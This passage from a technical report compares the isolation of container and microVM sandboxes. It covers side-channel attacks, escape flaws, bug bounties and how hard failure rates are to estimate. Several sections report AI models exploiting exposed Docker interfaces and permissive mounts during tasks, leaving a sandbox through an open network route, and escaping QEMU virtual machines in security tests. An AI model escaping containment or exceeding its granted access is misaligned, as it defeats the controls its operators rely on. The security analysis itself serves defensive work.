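Tenants on one host also share its processors, which keep traces of what each program has done. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these traces and may learn another tenant's secrets without breaking any access rule. None of the three sandboxes can intercept such an attack, because it consists of ordinary instructions that run directly on the processor.

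| Attack | Where researchers showed it | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Cache timing | Google Cloud Run, probably in gVisor | Most bits of a signing secret in another container |
| Spectre and MDS | Firecracker on a laboratory server | Data from test programs in another microVM |
| VMScape | QEMU on a KVM host | Memory of the QEMU process |
| L1TF Reloaded | Virtual machines on Google Cloud | A web server's key in another virtual machine |
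| Clock-speed fingerprinting | gVisor, Firecracker and Kata in a laboratory | Which program a sandbox is running |

In this report, an attack that can read chosen memory on the host or in another tenant's sandbox is an escape, however slow it is. An attack that only works out a key from timing or recognises another tenant's program is an isolation weakness because it gives no access to memory, though a stolen key can do just as much harm.

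### Caches, guesses and shared cores

Main memory is slow, so processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Each core has its own caches, and all the cores on a chip share a larger one, the last-level cache. A cache consists of many sets, each with room for about a dozen 64-byte lines, and every memory address belongs to one set.

In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has used the set and pushed out some of the attacker's data. The attacker learns when a neighbour used certain addresses, but not what they contain. This can be enough to steal a key if the neighbour's encryption software runs different code for a 0 in the key than for a 1.

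Speculative execution can also leak the contents of memory. A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data that determines which path to take. It predicts the path from past behaviour and keeps executing. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data those instructions loaded stays in the cache. Suppose they read a secret byte and used its value to choose which of 256 cache lines to load. The attacker can then time a read of each line, and the number of the fastest line is the value of the byte.

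In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor's guesses so that this mistake happens in the victim's code, which has to contain a suitable piece of code called a gadget. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) works without a gadget, using flaws in Intel processors that let the attacker's instructions briefly receive data another program left in a core's small internal buffers.

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two threads at once. The threads share the core's caches, buffers and branch predictor, so an attacker on one thread can observe a victim running on the other. With SMT off, tenants may still take turns on a core, and some traces of one tenant's activity remain when the next tenant runs.

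### Landing on the victim's machine

An attacker first has to get their code onto the victim's host, a step called co-location. On services that run functions or containers on demand, the provider chooses the host and does not reveal how it decides.

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) studied co-location on Google Cloud Run. The default environment used gVisor, and a newer one used lightweight virtual machines. To work out how Google placed containers, the researchers needed to recognise a host from inside a sandbox.

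gVisor hides the host's network address and uptime, but it does not intercept the instruction that reads the processor's timestamp counter. This counter starts at zero when the host boots and rises at a fixed rate, so a program can calculate the boot time:

boot time = current time − counter ÷ frequency

If the counter runs at 2 GHz and reads 1,728,000,000,000,000, the host booted 864,000 seconds ago, or ten days. Few hosts in a data centre boot in the same second, so the boot time and processor model together identify a host. In 14 of 15 experiments with 800 containers each, the team used these fingerprints to sort the containers by host without error.

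The fingerprints expire because the counter's real frequency differs slightly from the advertised one. With an error of 2,000 Hz at 2 GHz, the calculated boot time drifts by about 0.09 seconds a day, so a value rounded to the second changes within 12 days. On Cloud Run, about a tenth of the fingerprints expired within two days, so the team had enough time to follow most hosts.

In the virtual-machine environment, the processor subtracts an offset from the counter, so a guest can calculate only its own boot time. But KVM also gives the guest the counter's measured frequency, which varies from host to host. Linux rounds this figure to the nearest kilohertz, and on average two hosts shared each value. The virtual machines therefore revealed less about the host than gVisor did.

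The team confirmed that containers shared a host by making them use the processor's random number generator at the same time and checking whether they slowed each other down. Testing every pair among 800 containers would have required 319,600 tests, taken almost nine hours and cost about $645. Using the fingerprints to choose which containers to test together reduced this to one or two minutes and at most $3.

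The team found that Cloud Run spreads a service's containers over many hosts when demand rises suddenly. An attacker can create this demand by sending requests to their own service. In the largest data centre, the attacker's containers occupied 904 hosts at once, out of at least 1,702, at an estimated cost of $23. They shared hosts with 61% to 90% of the victim's containers in that data centre, and with all or nearly all of them in two others.

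Google classified the finding as an abuse risk when the team reported it in August 2023. At the time, the size of the data centre gave customers little protection, but Google may have changed its placement rules since then.

### Reading a signing secret through the cache

The same four researchers then tried to steal a secret from one Cloud Run container using another on the same host. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, in which they controlled both containers. gVisor was the default sandbox there, so both containers probably ran in it.

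The victim used an old version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to make digital signatures. Each signature needs a fresh random number called a nonce. Anyone who learns enough bits of several nonces can compute the private key. The old code processed the nonce one bit at a time and ran different instructions for a 0 than for a 1. These instructions were in different cache lines, so an attacker who watched the right cache set could work out the nonce's bits.

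Noise from other tenants made this difficult. On Cloud Run, background activity accessed each cache set an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine. The attacker also had to find the right set among 57,344. With the best earlier method, preparing to watch all of them would have taken 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run limited each request to an hour.

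The researchers cut this preparation to 2.4 minutes, mainly by using the core's smaller private cache to rule out most candidate addresses early. An attacker who knows which library the victim uses can narrow the search to 896 sets. Preparing those sets took about three seconds.

The researchers identified the victim's cache set by looking for regularly timed accesses. The signing code could use its cache line once every 4,850 processor cycles, or about 410,000 times a second at 2 GHz. Other tenants' activity lacks this rhythm, so the victim's set stood out even when its number of accesses looked normal.

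The team tried the attack on 52 pairs of containers and found a signal in 47. From those, it recovered a median of 81% of the nonce's 571 bits, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The whole attack took 19 seconds on average after co-location. Most of this was preparation, since the signing loop runs for less than 3 milliseconds.

*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025) notes that cloud companies remain sceptical about such attacks. AWS had dismissed last-level cache attacks as impractical in the security paper for its rented virtual machines. The Cloud Run result shows that noise and short running times are weaker obstacles than that dismissal suggests.

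The attack depended on an outdated library version with a known weakness, which the researchers chose to demonstrate their method. Modern encryption code is generally written to run the same instructions and use the same addresses whatever the key is, so there are no differences for this attack to measure. A customer can therefore do more to prevent the attack by updating the library than the operator can by changing the sandbox.

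### Spectre and MDS between Firecracker microVMs

AWS's design paper for Firecracker includes side channels among the threats Firecracker should withstand. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested Firecracker against such attacks on a server with an Intel Skylake processor. They ran an attacking program in one microVM and a victim in another, and ran the same programs directly on the host for comparison. Firecracker versions 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 gave the same results.

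For the Spectre tests, the researchers turned on the Linux defences that AWS recommended. They simulated a host without SMT by running both microVMs alternately on one processor thread.

| Variant | What the processor guesses wrongly | MicroVMs taking turns on one thread | MicroVMs on two threads of one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Which way a conditional branch goes | Leak | Leak with one of two training methods |
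| Spectre-BTB | Where an indirect jump leads | No leak | Leak with one of two training methods |
| Spectre-RSB | Where a function returns to | No leak | No leak |
| Spectre-STL | Whether a read depends on an earlier write | Not tested | Not tested |

The team did not test Spectre-STL between microVMs because no known attack uses it across processes. The training methods differ in whether the attacker's branch has the same address as the victim's or a different one that the processor treats as the same.

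Spectre-PHT is the most worrying result because it leaked even without SMT. The Linux kernel has barriers that protect its own code from this variant, but not a customer's program. The program's developers would have to add their own barriers, which would slow it down.

The Spectre-BTB leak may have come from a bug in Linux. One of the recommended defences should have stopped one thread from influencing the processor's branch predictions for the other. Google had reported that Linux 6.2 wrongly left this defence off in some configurations, and the team found the same faulty code in the older kernel on its server.

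These tests show that Firecracker does not stop Spectre, but they do not demonstrate an attack on a real customer. The researchers used prepared test programs as victims and turned off address randomisation, which normally makes it harder to find matching addresses. A real attacker would also have to find a usable gadget in the victim's software. The researchers consider the host kernel well protected, because Linux applies further defences each time control passes from a guest to the host.

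The MDS results were clearer evidence against relying on a single defence. Weissman and colleagues tested Medusa, a group of MDS attacks on the buffer where Intel processors combine several small writes into a larger one. With all the kernel's defences off, five combinations of attack and victim leaked data between microVMs. One of these did not leak when both programs ran directly on the host, so adding a virtual machine made that leak possible.

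Turning off SMT stopped only one of the five leaks. The Linux kernel's MDS defence, which clears the core's buffers before an untrusted program runs, stopped four when enabled on the host. Stopping the fifth required both measures. Enabling the kernel defence only inside the guests stopped just one leak, so customers cannot solve the problem themselves.

Turning off SMT was enough to stop five of the seven other MDS test programs that worked in Firecracker. Stopping one of the remaining two required the kernel defence, and stopping the other required both measures. Three of the seven depended on TSX, an optional Intel feature for handling several memory operations as one. The team had kept old processor firmware because an update would have disabled TSX, so a fully updated server would have been safe from those three.

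### Firecracker's guidance for production hosts

Weissman and colleagues compared their results with the host settings that Firecracker's documentation recommended in 2023. It advised operators to:

- turn off SMT
- keep the kernel's page tables separate from those of ordinary programs
- stop the kernel from merging identical memory pages
- enable the defences against Spectre and against L1TF, a flaw that exposes a core's first-level cache
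- use memory that resists Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby ones
- turn off swap, which moves memory to disk, or secure it

Page merging is dangerous because it can make two tenants share one physical copy of the same data. An attacker can then time their own access to that copy to learn whether the other tenant has recently used it. The jailer gives every microVM its own copy of the Firecracker program for a similar reason.

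The list omitted the kernel's MDS defence, so an operator who followed every item could still be exposed to most of the Medusa leaks. Because most Linux distributions turn this defence on by default, the gap mainly affected operators who had turned it off for speed or built their own kernel.

AWS told the researchers that extra measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker alone provides no such protection and relies on the processor's firmware and the host and guest kernels. AWS planned to update its recommendations.

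The team did not test gVisor or Kata. However, Spectre-PHT and Spectre-BTB also leaked data between ordinary processes on the host, and a gVisor sandbox consists of such processes. Kata, like Firecracker, relies on KVM and the host kernel. Operators of gVisor or Kata therefore have no good reason to expect better results on the same processor and kernel.

### VMScape and the return of L1TF

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, a Spectre-BTB attack in which a guest influences the processor's branch predictions while the VMM is running. According to the research summary published by Semiconductor Engineering, the underlying weakness affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake. On a Zen 4 host, a guest could read arbitrary memory, including disk encryption keys, from an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes a second.

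At this speed, a 256-bit key takes one second to read, but one mebibyte takes about nine hours and one gibibyte more than a year. An attacker therefore has to locate the key before reading it. PwnEscape, the software bug in the host's network code, returned about the same amount of memory with every packet.

Kata operators who use QEMU run the kind of process the researchers attacked, though the demonstration did not involve Kata. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the target more broadly as user-space hypervisor software, which would include Firecracker. A Firecracker process should contain few secrets apart from its own guest's data, so an attacker would probably gain less. gVisor's default mode does not use a virtual machine, so it is not exposed to this attack.

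The researchers proposed clearing the branch predictor whenever control passes from a guest to the host. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* describes this as a low-overhead fix. Intel worked with Linux developers to apply its existing defences to VMMs, so operators can protect their systems by updating the host kernel.

L1TF Reloaded is more serious because it reached other customers' machines on a commercial cloud. The attack combines two weaknesses that cloud companies had considered harmless or under control. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham describe it in *Rain* (2026).

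L1TF, discovered in January 2018, lets a guest on some older Intel processors read any data in a core's first-level cache, even if it belongs to the host or another guest. Cloud companies had added defences to keep other tenants' secrets out of that cache while an attacker could read it.

The other weakness is half a Spectre gadget. A full gadget loads a secret during a wrong guess by the processor and then leaves a trace that reveals its value, while a half gadget only loads the secret. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group, says such code is still very common because developers do not consider it dangerous by itself. In the combined attack, the half gadget brings the secret into the cache, and the attacker uses L1TF to read it there.

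In a demonstration on Google Cloud, the attackers learned which other customers were on the same host and which programs they were running. They also extracted a web server's private key from another virtual machine, in an average of 15 hours under noisy conditions and without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim.

In its disclosure report, VUSec judged that the flaw put Google's customers' data at direct risk, but weakened AWS's security without directly endangering customer data. The same processor flaw can therefore have very different consequences depending on the provider's other defences.

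Hertogh and colleagues attacked ordinary rented virtual machines rather than Firecracker or Kata, but both run on KVM, like the cloud hosts in the demonstration. An attacker would probably need root in the guest, because L1TF depends on controlling the guest's page tables, which a program in gVisor cannot do. Operators can rule out the attack by using processors without the L1TF flaw.

Some function services stop a program after 10 to 15 minutes, so a 15-hour attack could not finish in one run. Long-lived sandboxes, such as development environments that stay open for days, would give an attacker enough time.

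### Recognising a program from the processor's clock

Processors raise their clock speed under load and lower it when idle. Linux reports each core's current speed and updates it about every 10 milliseconds. In *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues used these readings to identify the program running in a sandbox.

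They took official container images from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software that includes databases and web servers. They started each one 100 times and recorded the core's speed for 40 seconds. They then trained a neural network on 60 of each image's recordings, used 20 to tune it and tested it on the remaining 20.

| Sandbox | Processor | Programs | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
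| Docker | Intel Cascade Lake | 126 | 83.0% |
| gVisor | Intel Cascade Lake | 126 | 71.2% |
| Firecracker | Intel Cascade Lake | 126 | 73.0% |
| Kata with encrypted memory | AMD EPYC | 107 | 79.1% |

A single random guess among 126 programs would be right less than 1% of the time. For Firecracker, the network's top five guesses included the correct program in 86.4% of cases. Knowing which database a neighbour runs helps an attacker choose an exploit, but does not reveal the data in it.

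For the gVisor and Firecracker tests, Dipta and colleagues assumed an attacker with an ordinary account on the host, such as an employee of the cloud company, rather than another tenant, because programs inside these two sandboxes cannot read the clock speeds. Docker containers can read them by default, so an operator who runs Docker containers next to gVisor or Firecracker sandboxes might let a tenant read them too.

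In these tests, each program also had a core to itself and stayed on it. In further tests with Docker, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points when ten containers ran on separate cores, and fell to 42.7% when two containers shared a core through SMT. The network could recognise only programs it had been trained on. Accuracy would probably be much lower on a busy host running customers' own software.

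The simplest defence is to let only root read the clock speeds. This does not stop a malicious administrator, which matters mainly to customers who use encrypted memory because they distrust the provider. Customers can also run extra work at random times to disguise their programs. In a test with Docker, this cut the attack's accuracy to 9%, but only to 50.2% when the attacker retrained the network on disguised recordings.

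### The price of not sharing

Turning off SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to Weissman and colleagues, and a function service could then serve about 30% fewer customers on the same hardware. AWS Lambda turns SMT off despite this loss. A provider that rents out whole cores can leave SMT on and give both threads of each core to the same customer, but this is difficult when thousands of short functions compete for the same cores.

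Flatcar, a Linux distribution for container hosts, recommends turning off SMT on affected Intel processors if the host runs untrusted virtual machines without other protection. It also offers a setting that turns SMT off only where a known flaw requires it. This preserves computing power on newer processors but doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws.

None of these measures stops the attack on Cloud Run, which worked between separate cores through the last-level cache. Zhao and colleagues point out that dividing this cache among tenants often needs complex hardware and slows programs down considerably. Designs that randomise where data goes in the cache are faster but do not guarantee security.

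The most reliable protection is to give each customer separate machines, but this loses most of the savings from sharing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left side channels out of their comparison because they assumed a single tenant on each host. Companies that use a sandbox only for their own AI agents may already be the sole tenant, but they still have to keep their own keys off the machine, because any secrets on the host share the processor with the untrusted code.

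## How often escapes have happened, compared with ordinary containers

There seems to be no public report of an attacker escaping from gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker to harm a real victim. Researchers, bug bounty hunters and the projects' own developers found the flaws described so far. Criminals routinely attack ordinary containers, by contrast, although many of these attacks exploit careless configuration rather than software flaws.

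A CVE count alone hides most of this difference, so the table also shows how many flaws let someone reach the host or another tenant, whether anyone demonstrated this on a commercial service, and whether attackers have used such flaws.

| Technology | Published flaws | Gave access to the host or another tenant | Shown on a production service | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | At least 6 | At least 6 | Azurescape, 2021 | Unclear |
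| Linux kernel, attacked from a namespace container | Hundreds | Unknown share | No reliable count | Yes |
| gVisor | 7 | 0 | None | None reported |
| Kata Containers | 15 | 7 | None | None reported |
| Firecracker | 6 | 0 from inside a guest | None | None reported |
| Linux kernel, attacked from a virtual machine | 5 | 5 | PwnEscape, memory leak only | None reported |

The runc row counts only escapes, so its first two figures are the same. The other rows count the flaws described in earlier sections, including one in Firecracker's jailer that has no CVE number.

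Four of Kata's 15 flaws let a hostile host attack the guest, which matters only to customers who distrust their provider. Of the seven that gave access to the host or a neighbour, four start from code inside a guest: the shared disk image and the mounting flaw of 2020, the read-only volumes that ajxchapman could write to, and the virtiofsd escape of May 2026. The other three require permission to create pods.

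gVisor's zero depends on the definition of an escape. Horn's renaming flaw did reach host files, but only from a Sentry that the attacker already controlled. Two of Firecracker's flaws could overwrite host files, but the attacker needed an account on the host. Two others might give an attacker control of the VMM, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

The last row consists of the flaw that Wilhelm described in 2021 and the four from 2026. They are not equally well proven, because Kim's public demonstrations of ITScape and Zapscape had help from a program on the host. These flaws also count toward the totals for Firecracker and Kata, since both run on the kernel where the flaws were found. Firecracker's record then includes a laboratory breakout and a leak of host memory on a live service. The table also leaves out processor flaws. Including them would add a second case on a live service,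 L1TF Reloaded, which read another virtual machine's memory on Google Cloud.

Kata's higher total doesn't mean it is the weakest of the three. The project includes a runtime, an agent, file sharing and a policy system for encrypted guests, while Firecracker only runs the virtual machine and leaves the rest to the operator or to other projects. Flaws in that other software, such as the firecracker-containerd weakness that let a user empty host files, don't appear in Firecracker's row.

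### The catalogue of exploited flaws

The US agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a remedy that owners can apply.

The Hacker News found that PwnEscape was not in the catalogue on 15 October 2026, the day the details came out. Attackers who learned of the flaw from the announcement had therefore hardly had time to use it.

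The catalogue does list Linux kernel flaws that can give an ordinary program root, including Dirty Cow and the 2022 bug Dirty Pipe, which let programs overwrite files they were only allowed to read. Both are dangerous on a host that runs namespace containers. But the entries don't record whether the victims used containers, so the catalogue can't show how often attackers used these bugs to escape from one.

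The stronger sandboxes' absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that they are secure. gVisor's developers often don't assign a CVE number to a flaw whose effects stay inside the sandbox. A successful escape can also go unnoticed, because an attacker with root on the host can delete the logs. Cloud companies run most of the large installations, and outsiders would usually learn of a break-in only if the company chose to disclose it.

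### Attacks that need no flaw

Docker has a control interface that other programs use to start and stop containers. Anyone who can send it commands can usually gain root on the host, because the interface can also give a container access to the host's files. Some operators expose the interface to the internet by mistake. Others make it available inside a container, or run containers in privileged mode, because a tool they use requires it. Criminals use automated scans to find such hosts, often to mine cryptocurrency on them.

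AI models have exploited the same mistakes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites developers' own safety reports describing models that exploited exposed Docker interfaces and overly permissive mounts while pursuing a task. It adds that large providers typically run AI agents in microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers. People who run agents on their own computers may therefore have the weakest isolation and the least experience configuring it.

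Misconfiguration may well account for most real break-ins through containers, though nobody has reliable totals. A stronger sandbox doesn't entirely prevent it. For example, an operator who connects a microVM to the host's Docker interface gives the guest a way out that requires no bug in Firecracker. The Google Cloud mistake that Chatelard found, which exposed an internal service to programs in gVisor, was also a misconfiguration.

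Some AI agents have left a sandbox through a network route that was open to them, as in an incident that OpenAI describes from an outside evaluation of its models. These incidents are not breaches of the isolation that gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker provides.

### Escapes through runc

runc needs root on the host to set up a container, and while it does so it handles files and paths that the container's image or code can influence. Its best-known escapes come from this overlap.

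CVE-2019-5736 let a container overwrite the runc program file on the host. The attacker needed root inside the container, which Docker grants by default. Someone also had to start a container from the attacker's image, or open a shell in a container the attacker already controlled. The next time the host used runc, it ran the attacker's code as root. The maintainers fixed the flaw in February 2019 by making runc run from a protected copy of itself.

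In CVE-2024-21626, runc left a handle to a host directory open while starting a container, and a malicious image could use it to gain access to the host's file tree. The January 2024 fix closes the handle before the container's code runs. Firecracker's jailer likewise closes inherited files before starting the VMM.

In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws. In each case, runc mounted something or wrote to a file while an attacker could still redirect the path, so an operation meant for the container could reach one of the host kernel's control files. The attacker generally had to be able to start containers with unusual mounts. These flaws resemble Kata's 2020 mounting flaw and the link flaws in Firecracker's jailer, where a program with root on the host also trusted a path that somebody else could change.

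None of the runc flaws affects the host side of gVisor or Kata. gVisor uses runsc instead of runc. Kata's agent sets up containers inside the guest, so a similar mistake in the agent would normally give an attacker root only in the guest.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov count four runc escapes and no gVisor escapes in the two years to May 2026. This is a fair comparison of two programs that do the same job for Docker, but it is based on few events. Three of the four runc escapes came out together in November 2025 and had closely related causes, so they are better treated as one discovery than as three independent failures.

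### Kernel flaws that ignore the container

An attacker in a namespace container can also bypass runc and attack the host kernel directly. Two Linux flaws from 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, show why namespaces offer little protection. Both let an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it was only allowed to read. The kernel keeps one such copy for the whole machine. Containers built from the same image layers usually share it, so a change made in one container can affect programs in another or on the host.

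Inside a virtual machine, the same attack would change only the guest kernel's copy, and gVisor's Sentry does not contain the faulty code.

Flaws that give an ordinary program root access are very common in Linux. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws of this kind in one scan and built a working exploit for each. The work cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw.

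Not all 948 kernel flaws would let an attacker escape a container. Some may need a system call that Docker's filter blocks, or a permission that containers lack. But if only one in ten were usable, there would still be about 95 ways to reach the host, compared with the six escapes counted for runc. This result matters more to the comparison with ordinary containers than all the CVE counts together, because the flaws were in the kernel that namespace containers share with the host.

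A Kata guest also runs Linux, so many of the same flaws could presumably give a program in a Kata container root access in the guest. Several of the host attacks described earlier, including the three KVM flaws and the virtiofsd escape, require guest root. Operators who relied on the guest kernel as a serious obstacle therefore have reason to assume that a capable attacker will get guest root.

### Azurescape

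The best-documented failure of ordinary containers on a commercial service is Azurescape, which Avrahami described in September 2021, a year after breaking out of Kata. Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that ran customers' containers, was still using a runc release from 2016, so an exploit for CVE-2019-5736 worked there more than two years after the fix.

The escape gave Avrahami root on the machine that hosted the container. It did not give him access to other customers, because Microsoft had given each customer a separate virtual machine. A second mistake, in how the service's Kubernetes cluster handled credentials, then gave him control of the whole cluster, including other customers' containers. Microsoft fixed the problems and said it had found no sign that anyone had used them to reach customers' data.

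In Azurescape, the virtual machine's isolation held, but Avrahami got around it through the software that managed the virtual machines. Stronger isolation of each container would probably still have prevented the attack, since Avrahami obtained the credentials while on the host. The attack also shows that the date of a CVE is a poor guide to exposure, because a flaw considered fixed in 2019 was open on a major cloud in 2021.

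### Vercel's challenge

Counts of published flaws don't measure how hard people tried to find them. The Vercel challenge that produced PwnEscape is more informative because its rules are public. Vercel opened it to all eligible researchers from 18 August to 1 September 2026. Participants attacked the live service and could use their own system image if the attack needed it.

Breaks included crashing another tenant's sandbox and getting past the network firewall to contact a forbidden address or obtain credentials that should never enter the guest. Rewards depended on the greatest damage the researcher could demonstrate.

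| Severity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Vercel paid only for attacks that worked, not for suspicious code found by reading the source. It also counted everything with the same root cause as one report, so the memory leak, host crash and root access that Yibelo's team got from PwnEscape are a single finding.

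According to Yibelo, PwnEscape was the only Critical finding in the final tally. The million-dollar pool could have paid for at least 20 Critical findings. SecurityLab's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) reports that Yibelo received the maximum $50,000, but notes that the payment alone does not prove that anyone saw real customers' data.

This is a good result for Firecracker's own code. Researchers had two weeks, a financial incentive and full control of the guest, and the one Critical finding went through the host's network code. The result doesn't rule out lesser findings in Firecracker, because taking control of the VMM without escaping its jail might have been rated below Critical.

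Some researchers who already had a full escape from KVM may also have taken it to Google, which pays $250,000 for one, five times Vercel's maximum. Two weeks is also short for anyone starting from nothing, although Yibelo's team needed only three days.

Before the challenge, Vercel ran a smaller test in which its chief technology officer had an open-weight AI model with no safeguards try to escape the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer.

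The firewall was a separate weak point. Yibelo's team also submitted a report on escaping the network restrictions. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October the startup AIR published a flaw in how the firewall handled digital certificates that let an agent send data outside the approved networks. A customer worried about data theft may care about such a flaw as much as about an escape from the microVM, but it should be counted separately because the code never leaves the guest.

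### Google's rewards

Google has paid researchers to attack both kinds of isolation, which allows a rough comparison. In its kCTF programme, which began in 2020, researchers start inside a container on a Kubernetes machine and try to break out, usually through the host's kernel. Google later moved the kernel part into a separate programme, kernelCTF. In June 2023, Google wrote that it had paid $1.8 million through kCTF, and it drew lessons from 42 submitted kernel exploits. About 60% of recent submissions used io_uring, the interface that Firecracker's filter still permits.

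kvmCTF, which started in 2024, pays much less for partial results: $50,000 for the ability to read arbitrary host memory and $20,000 for a crash of the host. The only full escape with a public report behind it seems to be the one that Kim based on Januscape.

Dozens of kernel exploits against one or a few KVM escapes is a large difference, and it is consistent with the design argument that a guest can reach much less of the host kernel than a container can. But the programmes ran for different lengths of time, and many more people know how to attack Linux system calls than KVM. Prices are also a poor guide to difficulty. Google's top reward for a kernel exploit in 2022 was about $133,000, roughly a hundred times the $1,280 cost of each of the 948 exploits produced by OpenAI's model, excluding the cost of developing the model.

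The unclaimed $100,000 reward for escaping the gVisor sandbox around Gemini adds little to the comparison, because nobody outside Google knows how many people have tried to earn it.

### An AI model against QEMU

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that the model escaped from a QEMU virtual machine on KVM three times. Counting the first as an escape is generous, because the attempt only crashed the host, but Dinaburg expected that the model would have succeeded after some revision. The second relied on known flaws that remained in Dinaburg's Linux distribution, and the flaws used in the third included some that nobody had reported before.

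Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for such a model because there is too much to attack. That conclusion applies more to QEMU than to Firecracker, because QEMU emulates far more devices and the second escape went through a networking library that Firecracker doesn't use. According to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, the company's recommendations include faster patching and specialised systems such as Firecracker.

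Kata operators who chose QEMU are in between, because they have QEMU's code on the host but Kata sets it up with fewer devices than a desktop virtual machine needs. The first attempt is relevant to all of them, and to Firecracker users, because it used Januscape, a flaw in KVM.

SecurityLab writes that in a September experiment an AI agent found ways out of QEMU and KVM but could not complete an escape from a Firecracker microVM. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports more cautiously that Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. This one series of failed attempts is encouraging, but PwnEscape became public a few weeks later, and a model that knew of it might have escaped.

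No published test seems to have given the same attackers the same amount of time against runc, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker. The closest is Andronchik and Lokhmakov's check of which risky kernel features a program can reach. It measures what is open to attack, not how often attacks succeed.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

A sandbox's failure rate would be the number of escapes divided by the number of serious attempts, but nobody knows how many serious attempts there have been. The number of sandboxes is not a substitute, because nearly all sandboxes on a service like AWS Lambda run customers' ordinary programs, which aren't written to escape.

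Even a clean record against skilled attackers is weak evidence of security when few have tried. If ten good teams each had a 26% chance of escaping, all ten would still fail about one time in 20. Ten failed attempts are therefore compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a one-in-four chance that a serious attempt succeeds. It would take about a hundred failed attempts, with no successes, to bring that figure down to 3%. For Firecracker's devices, the record consists of one failed attempt described in some detail, by Palmiotti's team, and an unknown number of people who entered Vercel's challenge and found nothing.

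For a long time, few people may have tried to escape from Docker. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for attacks on widely used software, began in 2007. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024) announced the contest's first attempt to escape from Docker in March 2024, so the lack of Docker escapes at earlier contests is not evidence of Docker's strength.

Many large installations also differ from the public code. Ant Group runs its own version of gVisor, and AWS told Weissman and colleagues that it protects its services with measures beyond those in Firecracker. Public lists of flaws may therefore omit some that affect private versions and include others that don't work against them.

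CVE numbers are assigned too unevenly to correct for any of this. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated eight attacks on Kata and Firecracker, only one of which had a CVE number. Dinaburg's second escape combined a flaw that had a CVE number with a bug that the developers had fixed without giving it one. An operator who installed only the updates that came with a CVE would have missed the fix for that bug.

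Severity ratings for the same flaw can also differ. According to DonWeb News (2026), the kernel developers gave PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat gave it 8.8, while Ubuntu rated it "medium". A count of only critical flaws would include or omit it depending on whose ratings were used.

It can even be unclear which product a flaw belongs to. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who announced the finding on 3 October as a flaw in KVM. It turned out to be in the IPv4 code. News reports then described it as a break of Vercel's sandbox, of KVM and of Firecracker, so a careless count would include the same flaw three times.

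The largest distortion is that people searched much harder for flaws in 2026. The next table lists the flaws in the sandboxes and in the kernel beneath virtual machines by the year they became public.

| Technology | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | 4 | 0 by 20 May |
| Kata Containers | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Firecracker | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Linux kernel, attacked from a virtual machine | 1 | 0 | 4 |

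The last three rows contain only one flaw from the four years to the end of 2025, but many of the bugs disclosed since then already existed. The code behind PwnEscape dates from 2008 and the code behind Januscape from 2010. The low count therefore mainly shows that nobody had found these bugs, or that nobody had reported them, rather than that the designs had matured.

AI models did part of the new searching for flaws. Yibelo's team used one to find PwnEscape, and the AI company Anthropic reported the queue flaw in Firecracker. At $1,280 for a working kernel exploit, many more people can afford a search that once took a specialist months. gVisor's count of zero for 2026 covers less than five months and ends before most of these results appeared. No one has yet published a search of its Sentry on the scale of the one that found 948 flaws in Linux.
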